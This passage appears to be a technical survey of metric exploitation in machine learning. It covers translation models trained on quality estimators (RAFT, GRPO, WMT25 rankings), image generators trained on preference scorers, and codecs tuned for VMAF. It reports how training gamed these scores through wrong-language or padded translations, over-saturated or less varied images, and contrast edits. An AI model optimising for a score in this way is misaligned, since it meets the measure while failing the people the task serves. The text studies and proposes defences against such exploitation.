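1. Take 1,024 source sentences and sample eight translations of each.
2. Score the translations with a quality estimator and keep the best one for each sentence.
3. Train the translator on these winners as if they were human translations.
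4. Repeat with the updated translator, for 10 or 20 rounds.

Each round reranks candidate translations with QE, then trains the model to imitate the top-ranked ones. Repeating this increases the optimisation pressure, because a fault in the translations selected in one round becomes more common among the next round's candidates.

In many of the training runs, the reward kept rising while translation quality, as measured by BLEURT, fell. The estimators sometimes gave high scores to translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, the estimator COMET-QE-DA gave a correct English translation 2.84, but gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented drinking tips and 4.58 to a German translation. Such errors were rare early in training but could become much more common later.

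The researchers' remedy was a penalty for errors that a program can detect:

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if the length ratio is outside a set range or the language is wrong}\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$r(x,y)$ is the estimator's score for translation $y$ of source $x$. RAFT trains only on the highest-scoring candidate, so a penalty of minus infinity excludes any candidate that receives it.

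The table shows average BLEURT scores on the test sets. LLaMA-2 is a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and NLLB is a dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion. The high-resource languages are English, German and Chinese, and the low-resource group pairs Ukrainian with English and Czech. COMET-QE-MQM is the first estimator, trained further on MQM ratings.

| Translator | Languages | Estimator | Before RAFT | After RAFT | After RAFT with penalty |
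|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | High-resource | COMET-QE-DA | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2 | High-resource | COMET-QE-MQM | 67.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | Low-resource | COMET-QE-DA | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA-2 | Low-resource | COMET-QE-MQM | 58.6 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| NLLB | High-resource | COMET-QE-DA | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| NLLB | High-resource | COMET-QE-MQM | 61.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| NLLB | Low-resource | COMET-QE-DA | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |
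| NLLB | Low-resource | COMET-QE-MQM | 59.4 | 51.9 | 65.6 |

Training without the penalty improved BLEURT scores in six of the eight settings and seriously damaged the translator in the other two. The table may not show some declines, because the researchers kept the version of each translator that did best on separate development data. During training with COMET-QE-DA, BLEURT scores fell at some point in three of the four settings.

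In the worst setting, COMET scores did not reflect the damage, even though COMET uses reference translations. Its average score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT fell by 18 points. From Czech into Ukrainian, COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8 as BLEURT dropped from 43.4 to 30.1. When the researchers inspected the output, they found many translations in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET does not penalise this error because the metric is similar to the estimator that supplied the reward.

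Professional translators also compared LLaMA-2's translations between English and Chinese before and after training with the penalty. They judged the trained version better or equally good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. This supports using an estimator as a reward, although the figures include ties. It doesn't show that people noticed a benefit from the penalty itself, because the translators didn't see output from a model trained without it. Training without the penalty had also worked fairly well in this setting.

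### Reinforcement learning on MetricX

More recent work mostly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that learns from all the sampled translations instead of only the best. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes a growing body of such work, including a language model trained with COMET as its reward. For each source text, GRPO samples a group of translations and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As in minimum risk training, the update favours translations that score above the average, so it can favour a bad translation if the others score lower.

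In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger with four faulty outputs from a model asked to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. They scored the outputs with MetricX-24, without a reference translation and with the sign reversed, so that 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst. The last column shows the advantage each output would receive if these four were the whole group.

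| Output | MetricX-24 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese translation, then a label and the same translation again | −2.91 | −0.75 |
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 | +0.58 |
| The English sentence reworded in English | −3.08 | −1.16 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause added | −2.05 | +1.33 |

Training on this group would encourage invented additions and translation into Korean. If the group had included a correct translation, it might have scored higher than all four outputs, but MetricX scored even these within about three points of perfect. xCOMET gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100. Liu and colleagues report that training on such scores can produce a model that only repeats the source sentence.

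Whether a model benefits from copying the source text depends on the estimator. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, gave a larger version of CometKiwi the source text in place of a translation. The estimator scored these copies at 0.23 on average and the human translations at 0.55. Training on it would therefore discourage copying unless the model's translations scored even lower.

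Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks to the MetricX score $r_{\text{qe}}$:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ r_{\text{qe}}(x,y)+20\,r_{\text{wa}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The word-alignment score $r_{\text{wa}}$ measures whether the source and the translation cover the same content. A multilingual language model pairs words from the two texts that have similar meanings. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, recall is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source, and $r_{\text{wa}}$ is their F1 score.

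Suppose a 20-word source and a 20-word translation have 18 matching pairs. Precision and recall are both 0.9, which adds a bonus of 18 points to the reward. If the translator appends five invented words, precision falls to 0.72 and the bonus falls to 16. This two-point loss is larger than the spread of MetricX scores in the table.

Each fix to the reward gave the model a new way to exploit it. Neither MetricX nor word alignment checks which language the translation is in, so the reward needed a language-identification program. Word alignment also favours words copied from the source, which can lead the model to mix languages, and the language-identification program often missed this. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second program that masks foreign passages before the reward is computed.

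They trained models on 250 sentences for each selected language direction and tested them on 1,414 directions. Their version of LLaMAX, a multilingual language model, beat the original by a large margin. MetricX was both part of the reward and one of the evaluation metrics, so better MetricX scores are weak evidence by themselves. They also evaluated with BLEU and a Gemini judge, and gave translations in the wrong language the lowest possible score on the neural metrics.

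Other developers combine a learned metric with a fixed formula. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a system for 1,600 languages, gives equal weight to MetricX and chrF++ and penalises drift from the model's earlier behaviour. chrF++ needs a reference translation, but it would give a low score to a translation in the wrong script or full of invented text, because few character sequences would match the reference.

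### Length bias in quality estimators

Checks for extreme length don't catch a mild preference for shorter or longer translations. In *Penalizing Length* (October 2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported that several quality estimators have such biases, and tested for them in two ways.

The first test used professionally revised human translations from English into ten languages. The researchers took the first five segments of each document, which were one or two sentences long, and built longer passages by adding one segment at a time. They treated the translations as error-free, so the score should have stayed the same as the passage grew.

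The second test compared two translations of the same text. A language model rephrased human translations, and the researchers selected pairs that a reference-based version of MetricX scored similarly. Two professional annotators then judged each pair, and the researchers kept the 1,759 pairs that both considered equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version higher half the time.

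| Metric | Drop in score from one segment to five (0–100 scale) | Shorter version preferred, from English | Shorter version preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B as judge | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned as judge | 1.7–5.3 | – | – |
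| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 1.8–8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | – | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Every metric in the first test gave longer passages lower scores in all ten languages. On this scale, a minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points and a major error lowers it by 20. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large to come from occasional translation flaws.

This argument depends heavily on the translations being almost perfect. In the 2021 study of MBR decoding, annotators gave human translations an average of 0.39 error points per segment. At that rate, adding four segments would lower the score by about 6 points on the 0–100 scale, similar to many of the drops. The revised translations were probably better than the ones in that study, but part of the decline may still reflect real errors.

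The second test is more convincing because people confirmed that the paired translations were equally good. With roughly 900 pairs in each direction, a deviation of about three percentage points from 50% could be chance. The larger deviations show that MetricX is clearly biased toward shorter translations from English, CometKiwi is clearly biased toward shorter translations into English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is more strongly biased toward longer ones.

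Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX's penalty for long passages to its training data. Long passages are more likely to contain an error, so the data include few long examples with a perfect rating, and the model learns to associate length with errors. Using a larger model didn't help. In translations from English, the preference for shorter versions was 51.6% for the smallest MetricX-24 model and 54.7% for the largest.

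They propose training the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying by the length to recover an ordinary score. This reduced the penalty in passages of more than three segments, and agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original metric's. Giving a metric a reference translation also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The study didn't use these metrics to train translation models or rerank their outputs, but its two tests have different implications for those uses. A penalty for long passages matters most when a developer compares scores across different texts. For example, filtering training data by score could discard good translations of long passages. In reranking and GRPO, the candidates being compared are all translations of the same source, so much of this penalty should cancel out.

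The preferences in the second test would not cancel out. Reranking with CometKiwi could favour shorter English translations, and training on it could make them shorter, especially with GRPO, which magnifies small differences in score. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge would favour longer ones. In the whisky example, a COMET estimator rewarded a translation that was far too long, so a preference measured on good translations doesn't predict which faults training will exploit.

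### How WMT25 ranked systems automatically

The annual WMT competitions can show the combined effect of training and reranking with metrics, because they rank many of the same systems by both automatic metrics and human ratings. In 2024, Unbabel's Tower-70B, which reranked its translations with COMET, ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics but not by human ratings.

The 2025 organisers combined five metrics into a score called AutoRank, as *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* explains:

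- GPT-4.1 and Command A, a language model from Cohere, acted as judges without a reference.
- MetricX-24 and xCOMET-XL compared each translation with a reference.
- CometKiwi-XL scored each translation from the source alone.

They first put the metrics on a common scale. If $x_s^{(m)}$ is the average score of system $s$ on metric $m$, its scaled score is

$$z_s^{(m)}=\frac{x_s^{(m)}-\text{median}^{(m)}}{Q_{100}^{(m)}-Q_{25}^{(m)}}$$

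where $Q_{100}$ is the best system's score and $Q_{25}$ the score at the 25th percentile. Leaving the weakest quarter out of the denominator stops one very bad system from squeezing the others together. The organisers averaged the five scaled scores and stretched the result so that the best system had an AutoRank of 1 and the worst of $N$ systems had $N$. An AutoRank of 3.4 is therefore a position on this scale, and the system with that score may still be second. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, on which nobody had established that the learned metrics were reliable, they used only chrF++.

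The organisers warned that learned metrics often agree closely with one another, and that some participants had used the same judging prompt as a training reward.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Tencent's 7-billion-parameter system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had the best AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human annotators preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, and it beat or tied with every other system in 14 of the 16 pairs they evaluated. The table shows five of those pairs. A range means the annotators' scores did not clearly separate the systems in it. The human ranks include the human translation as a competitor.

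| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT: AutoRank | Human rank | Human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AutoRank | Human rank | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 2 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 1 | 88.7 |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 6–11 | 83.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 5 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 2–4 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4 | 60.6 |

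Kocmi and colleagues describe Shy-hunyuan-MT's results in human evaluation as considerably below those of the top systems, but the gap varied widely. In ten of the 16 language pairs, the top of its rank range was fourth place or better. Among systems with open weights and no more than 20 billion parameters, it was also the best in ten pairs. It was a strong small system, but the automatic ranking exaggerated its quality.

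In Arabic, a system could have a high AutoRank and a very low human score without having been trained on a metric, because the automatic metrics mostly failed to detect the wrong variety of the language. The task asked for Egyptian Arabic, but many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, which annotators penalised severely. AyaExpanse-8B, a general language model that the organisers added themselves, scored only 2.0.

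### Did the training reward cause the gap?

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they trained the system. They first trained a language model on translation data, then applied GRPO with the reward

$$r=0.2\cdot\text{BLEU}+0.4\cdot\text{xCOMET}+0.4\cdot\text{DeepSeek}$$

The last term is a quality score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. They then generated five candidate translations for each source text and used the same reward to train a second model to choose among the candidates or combine them into a new translation.

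AutoRank included a version of xCOMET and two other language models as judges, so 80% of the reward came from the same kinds of metric as the ranking. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain the gap, and the separate metric scores partly support this explanation. Higher is better in every row.

| Metric | Shy, English–Czech | Gemini, English–Czech | Shy, Japanese–Chinese | Gemini, Japanese–Chinese |
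|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.629 | 0.596 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.5 | −6.2 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.577 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 85.5 | 84.8 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 |

For Czech, Shy-hunyuan-MT's whole lead came from the three metrics trained on human ratings, while both judges ranked Gemini higher, as the annotators did. MetricX and CometKiwi were not part of the reward, but they may share some of xCOMET's errors. Using five metrics instead of one didn't correct the ranking for Japanese into Chinese, where all five ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, although annotators gave it 6.1 error points and Gemini 4.4.

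This doesn't prove that the reward caused the gap. Zheng and colleagues didn't submit a version trained without the reward, and their system differs from Gemini in many other ways. The reward may also have improved the translations, but by less than the metrics suggest.

Results from other entries are mixed. *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (Tan and Monz, 2025) describes Kaze-MT, which sampled 512 Japanese-to-Chinese translations from an existing language model, without training it further, and reranked them by their average rank on CometKiwi, MetricX-24 and a third estimator. Kaze-MT came fourth of 41 systems in the automatic ranking, AutoRank, but annotators placed it between eighth and 13th. GPT-4.1 had a slightly worse AutoRank, but annotators placed it between third and seventh. A similar gap between automatic and human rankings can therefore occur when estimators are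 used only for reranking, even when three are combined. Tan and Monz acknowledge that AutoRank may have favoured their system because it includes metrics related to their estimators.

The opposite happened to Algharb, a system from Alibaba. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025*, trained it with reinforcement learning and chose its outputs with a method that combines word alignment and MBR decoding. Its AutoRank for English into Chinese was 4.2, well behind Shy-hunyuan-MT's, but annotators placed it first. Optimising for quality signals doesn't necessarily lower a system's human ranking. The effect probably depends on which signals a developer uses and how strongly the training optimises for them.

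Tencent changed the reward for its next translation system. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language-model judge that scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately, and the developers combine these scores into one reward. Separate scores may make omissions in fluent translations easier to catch, but the reward still depends on what the judge can detect.

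### New rules for WMT26

The 2025 organisers used AutoRank to choose systems for human evaluation. In each language pair, they first took the eight best smaller open systems, then added the next best systems of any kind until they had about 18. The remaining systems kept their AutoRank as their official result. A developer could therefore gain a place in the human evaluation by optimising for the metrics, possibly displacing a better system that had not been optimised for them.

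WMT (2026) announced that its next competition would stop using automatic metrics to drop weak systems and would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking. Annotators would instead evaluate every submission except clearly broken systems and, if there were too many entries, the worst unrestricted systems. To make this affordable, the organisers planned to vary how many translations they sampled from each system. Developers can still train and rerank with learned metrics under these rules, but systems no longer qualify for human evaluation by scoring well on those metrics.

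## Image preference models and the VMAF video score

Developers of image generators also train on learned metrics that score one output at a time, as translation developers do with quality estimators. These metrics can't detect repetition, and training on them often makes a generator's pictures more alike. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it gets worse when a generator keeps making the same picture. VMAF, Netflix's score for video, rises with sharpening and extra contrast, which viewers may like in moderation, even when they are overdone.

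### How the image scorers work

CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP turns the picture into a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the text into a vector $\mathbf{c}$, and the score is

$$\text{CLIPScore}=w\cdot\max\left(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\,0\right)$$

The constant $w$ is 2.5, so scores can range from 0 to 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) explains. For instance, a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the metric to judge image captions without human-written references. Developers of image generators instead keep the text fixed and use the metric to judge the image.

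An aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive a picture is without using the prompt. A popular one from the organisation LAION is a small network that takes CLIP's features as input. According to *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), it was also used to filter Stable Diffusion's training pictures. A generator can raise the predictor's score with an attractive picture that doesn't match the prompt. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses the term "semantic collapse" for the extreme case, in which the content becomes unrecognisable.

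Preference models take the prompt as well as the picture. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another network that relates images to text, while PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between pictures. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the training data for the last two. HPSv2 was trained on about 434,000 pictures arranged in pairs, and one annotator chose the better picture in each pair. Its developers used ChatGPT to clean many of the prompts, partly to reduce sexual content. PickScore's data came from a web application where users wrote any prompt they liked and chose between two pictures. The paper warns that training on PickScore may therefore produce more sexual images even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

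### Sampling and gradient methods

Developers can train a diffusion model to raise a score either by reinforcement learning or by following the scorer's gradient.

In reinforcement learning, each update makes the denoising steps behind the higher-scoring pictures more probable. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO apply GRPO, the method that developers use to train translators on quality estimators, to image generators. If $s(x)$ is the score of picture $x$ and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ produces it, the basic update follows

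$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s(x)]=\mathbb{E}\left[s(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The gradient methods ReFL and DRaFT differentiate the scorer itself. They generate a picture $x_\theta$ and carry the gradient back from its pixels to the generator's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\,s(x_\theta)=\left(\frac{\partial x_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_x s(x_\theta)$$

The last factor shows how changing each pixel would affect the score. Sampling gives only one number per picture, so it is much slower at finding small changes that raise the score.

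A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values. By a rough calculation, changing them all by small random amounts typically moves the score about 1/887 as much as an equally large change along the gradient (887 is the square root of 786,432). The best of 100 random changes achieves only about 0.3% of the gradient's gain. The gap is smaller in practice because a generator's samples differ in meaningful ways, such as lighting and composition. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce a fault that appears in a sampled picture, whereas a gradient can build up a fine pattern that no earlier picture contained.

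Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier study that proposed reinforcement learning for this reason, but describe the greater risk from gradients as a hypothesis. Generators trained with reinforcement learning can collapse too. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) trained generators on LAION's aesthetic score with DRaFT and with DDPO, a reinforcement learning method. For both methods, it had to take its example pictures from the last version of the generator before a significant collapse.

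### Saturated colours and distorted objects

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B separately on each of several scores. The model generates pictures piece by piece instead of by removing noise. The scores included HPS, the family of preference models to which HPSv2 belongs; Grounding DINO, an object detector that can check whether the requested objects are present; and a language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

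Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt. PickScore, which was not used in training, did not improve consistently. The pictures developed vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, over-saturated colours. Training on the other two scores produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, and both the aesthetic and preference scores fell. Combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier results, but the pictures still looked over-saturated.

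All of these training runs also produced distorted objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, where each pair shared a prompt and only one picture had such distortions. They then checked how often each scorer rated the undistorted picture higher, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

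| Scorer | Faultless picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward (a language model trained to score pictures) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

HPS did about as well as guessing, so training on it would do little to discourage these faults. The aesthetic predictor scored the faulty picture higher more than half the time, so training on it could encourage them.

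HPS training still improved the model's scores on WISE, a benchmark in which a language model grades pictures. Prompt matching rose from 0.242 to 0.296, realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and aesthetics from 0.379 to 0.612. Adding a penalty for visible faults to the reward raised realism further, to 0.576, but lowered aesthetics to 0.547. Some of the aesthetic gain may therefore have depended on making the pictures less realistic.

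Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 steps of HPS training because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards. That collapse was a breakdown of training rather than metric exploitation, which would have kept HPS high. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a clearer case of exploitation on the diffusion-type model FLUX.1-dev, where HPSv2 kept rising but the pictures became severely over-saturated around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward instead of HPSv2 pushed the pictures towards an unnaturally dark style.

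*Pref-GRPO* attributes this partly to GRPO's rescaling of scores within each group, which magnifies the differences between nearly equal scores. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and pictures optimised for HPSv2 deteriorated sooner. This fits the explanation, but two scorers are too few to establish it.

The direction of the damage depends on the scorer. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained models that fill in missing parts of a picture. HPSv2 gave higher scores to bright, colourful and detailed images, and PickScore to dim, muted and simple ones. The same bias could help one model and harm another. PickScore suited BrushNet, whose pictures were already vivid, and HPSv2 suited FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures were plain. Averaging the choices of several scorers reduced both biases.

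### Higher scores with less variety

When a metric scores each picture separately, a generator gets the highest average score by always making the picture that scores best. Suppose a generator draws three different dogs equally often, and the pictures score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.9. Drawing only the third dog raises the average to 1.0, even though none of the pictures has improved.

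*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* measured this effect while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It used ImageReward as a held-out metric and measured variety by how much pictures for the same prompt differed in the feature space of the DreamSim network.

| Prompts | Training | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Before | 0.84 | 0.302 |
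| GenEval | After 30 steps | 1.12 | 0.179 |
| DrawBench | Before | 0.86 | 0.274 |
| DrawBench | After 30 steps | 1.03 | 0.186 |

With further training, the ImageReward score on the GenEval prompts rose to about 1.2, while variety stayed at roughly half its original level. A held-out scorer therefore doesn't reveal the loss of variety if it also judges pictures one at a time. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO reached very high HPS scores but lost significant variety.

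### What people thought of the pictures

*GDRO* (2026) asked people to compare pictures from the original FLUX.1 with pictures from several stages of Flow-GRPO training. Their ratings showed that training had made the pictures worse and less faithful to their prompts. In the paper's examples, all the pictures received full marks on their task, but the over-optimised ones had lost most of their detail.

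Moderate training on a preference model can still help. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that training on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 or its own newer HPSv3 made pictures better and more attractive, and that HPSv3 was exploited less than the others. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) found relatively little exploitation of PickScore in experiments that also used narrower scores for composition and text rendering.

*HPSv3++* (2026) tested whether a better scorer also makes a better training target by training the image generator Qwen-Image with two scorers, HPSv3 and an improved version, HPSv3++, under otherwise identical settings. Twelve annotators compared the results on 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ pictures 77.5% of the time. The comparison didn't include the untrained generator, so it doesn't show how much either scorer improved the pictures.

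People's choices are an imperfect measure of quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that participants tended to rate pictures with more attractive faces higher, even when those pictures were of equal or lower quality. Preference models learned this bias, and making them agree more closely with human raters wouldn't remove it. The bias also distorted leaderboards and the output of generators trained with these models.

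### How VMAF scores a video

VMAF compares a processed video with the original and normally gives a score from 0 to 100. Netflix designed it to measure damage from compression and resizing. According to Netflix's *VMAF* software page, the Alliance for Open Media, which developed the AV1 video format, has made VMAF the standard measuring tool for its tests of codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video or images. Codec developers therefore have good reason to raise their VMAF scores.

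VMAF is only partly learned. Hand-designed formulas compute several features of the video, and a regression model trained on viewers' ratings combines them. *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020) explains why two of these features increase when contrast is raised.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. For each small area $i$, let $S_i$ be the strength of the original signal, $g_i$ the factor by which processing multiplied it, $V_i$ the noise that processing added, and $N$ the noise in human vision. Then

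$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\sum_i\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{g_i^2S_i}{V_i+N}\right)}{\sum_i\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{S_i}{N}\right)}$$

Compression normally makes $g_i$ less than 1, so VIF falls below 1. Increasing the contrast can make both greater than 1. Suppose a single area has $S/N=15$ and an editor multiplies its contrast by 1.5 without adding noise. The denominator is $\log_2 16=4$ and the numerator is $\log_2 34.75\approx5.12$, so the VIF is 1.28, which means the measured information is 28% higher for the edited picture than for the original.

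The detail loss metric (DLM) measures how much fine detail remains. It normally caps each detail at its original strength, but the cap is lifted when horizontal and vertical details have changed in proportion, a sign of increased contrast. A detail that grows from 10 to 15 then counts as 15 instead of 10, so DLM can also exceed 1.

### Removing credit for enhancement

In 2020 Netflix added a "no enhancement gain" version, VMAF NEG, which limits both features. It replaces $g_i$ with $\min(g_i,1)$ in the VIF formula, so the invented example scores 1 instead of 1.28. In DLM, it counts the strengthened detail as 10 instead of 15.

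Li tested both versions on one frame of a standard test video, with the score's usual upper limit of 100 switched off to make the effect visible. The last two rows compare output from libaom, an AV1 encoder, with and without a setting that tunes it for VMAF.

| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast increased by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
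| Compressed with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom, tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

NEG reversed the ranking of the two compressed frames. It also scored both enhanced frames well below the original, probably because the limits remove credit where an edit strengthens detail but keep the penalty where the edit weakens or distorts it.

Most of the gain from tuning came from changing the picture before compression. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) cites results from libaom's developers in which preprocessing cut the data needed for a given VMAF score by 37.91%, while improving only the encoder's own choices cut it by 4.69%.

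Li found that NEG and ordinary VMAF correlated equally well with viewers' ratings on two sets of videos. These videos had been compressed and resized but not enhanced. A standard validation study therefore could not have distinguished ordinary VMAF, which rewards excessive contrast, from NEG, which doesn't.

### What viewers thought of higher VMAF scores

In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues searched for edits that raised VMAF across 618 videos. The most effective edit was a form of histogram equalisation that adjusts contrast separately in different parts of the frame. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. The gains remained after compression.

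Siniukov and colleagues then showed 114 people pairs of versions of six videos. The edits had raised VMAF by an average of 46%, but viewers chose the original in 58.3% of its comparisons with edited versions. The researchers take this to mean that the versions were mostly indistinguishable, although it could also reflect a mild preference for the original.

The average hides large differences between edits. Viewers liked a tone-mapping method, which redistributes brightness, better than every other version, including the original. They liked a combination of sharpening and brightness correction least. The two edits raised VMAF by similar amounts, about 37% and 35%, so the increase in VMAF didn't show which one viewers preferred.

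NEG was harder to exploit, but the combination that viewers liked least still raised it by an average of 5.93% and a maximum of 23.6%, with gains above 5% in 15 of 22 videos.

### Training codecs on VMAF NEG

These edits were standard filters with adjustable settings. Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) applied much more optimisation pressure in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*. They used a differentiable version of NEG to train neural image codecs on its gradient, training either the encoder, which compresses the picture, or the decoder, which reconstructs it.

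The table also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a fixed formula based on the squared difference between each pixel and the original. Higher scores are better on both metrics. The NEG scores are for brightness only.

| Codec | Part trained on NEG | NEG before | NEG after | PSNR before (dB) | PSNR after (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | Encoder | 79.8 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
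| Cheng2020 | Decoder | 79.8 | 85.1 | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Mbt2018 | Encoder | 78.8 | 82.5 | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Mbt2018 | Decoder | 78.8 | 82.0 | 31.7 | 20.9 |
| TCM | Encoder | 87.2 | 89.4 | 35.2 | 31.9 |
| TCM | Decoder | 87.2 | 89.9 | 35.2 | 13.6 |

For Cheng2020's decoder, the drop in PSNR corresponds to a squared error roughly 59 times larger. Its pictures had horizontal lines and ripples around edges. The other two decoders added fine checkerboard patterns, noticeable on close inspection. A change in overall brightness or colour can also lower PSNR, so some of these pictures may look less bad than their scores imply. The researchers showed examples but didn't collect viewers' ratings.

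Training the decoder did far more damage than training the encoder, and it often raised the NEG score only slightly more. With Mbt2018, the score was slightly lower than with encoder training. A trained decoder can add new patterns, while a trained encoder is limited to pictures the unchanged decoder can produce. Most of the damage came from the decoder's last few layers. Training only Cheng2020's final block, which has about 10,000 parameters, lowered PSNR to 23.5 dB after one pass through the training data.

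Mixing NEG with other measures prevented the collapse. When the picture-quality part of the loss was 80% squared pixel error, 10% NEG and 10% a structural similarity measure, TCM's decoder kept a PSNR of 35.3 dB. Its NEG score was 88.0, compared with 87.4 after training on squared error alone. That gain is about a quarter of the gain from training on NEG alone.

### When enhancement pleases viewers

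Removing all credit for enhancement creates a different error, because some enhancement improves a video for its viewers. Li acknowledges this, and the popularity of tone mapping in the 2021 study supports it. But viewers' approval depends on how much enhancement is applied.

As an invented example of how a metric can diverge from viewers' preferences, suppose viewers' liking for an edit of strength $a$ is $2a-a^2$, while the metric's score rises by $2a$. At a strength of 0.2, liking is 0.36 and the score gain is 0.40, so the metric seems accurate. Liking peaks at a strength of 1 and falls back to zero at 2, where the score gain has reached 4. A metric that gives no credit for the edit at any strength avoids rewarding excessive editing but also misses the real improvement from milder edits.

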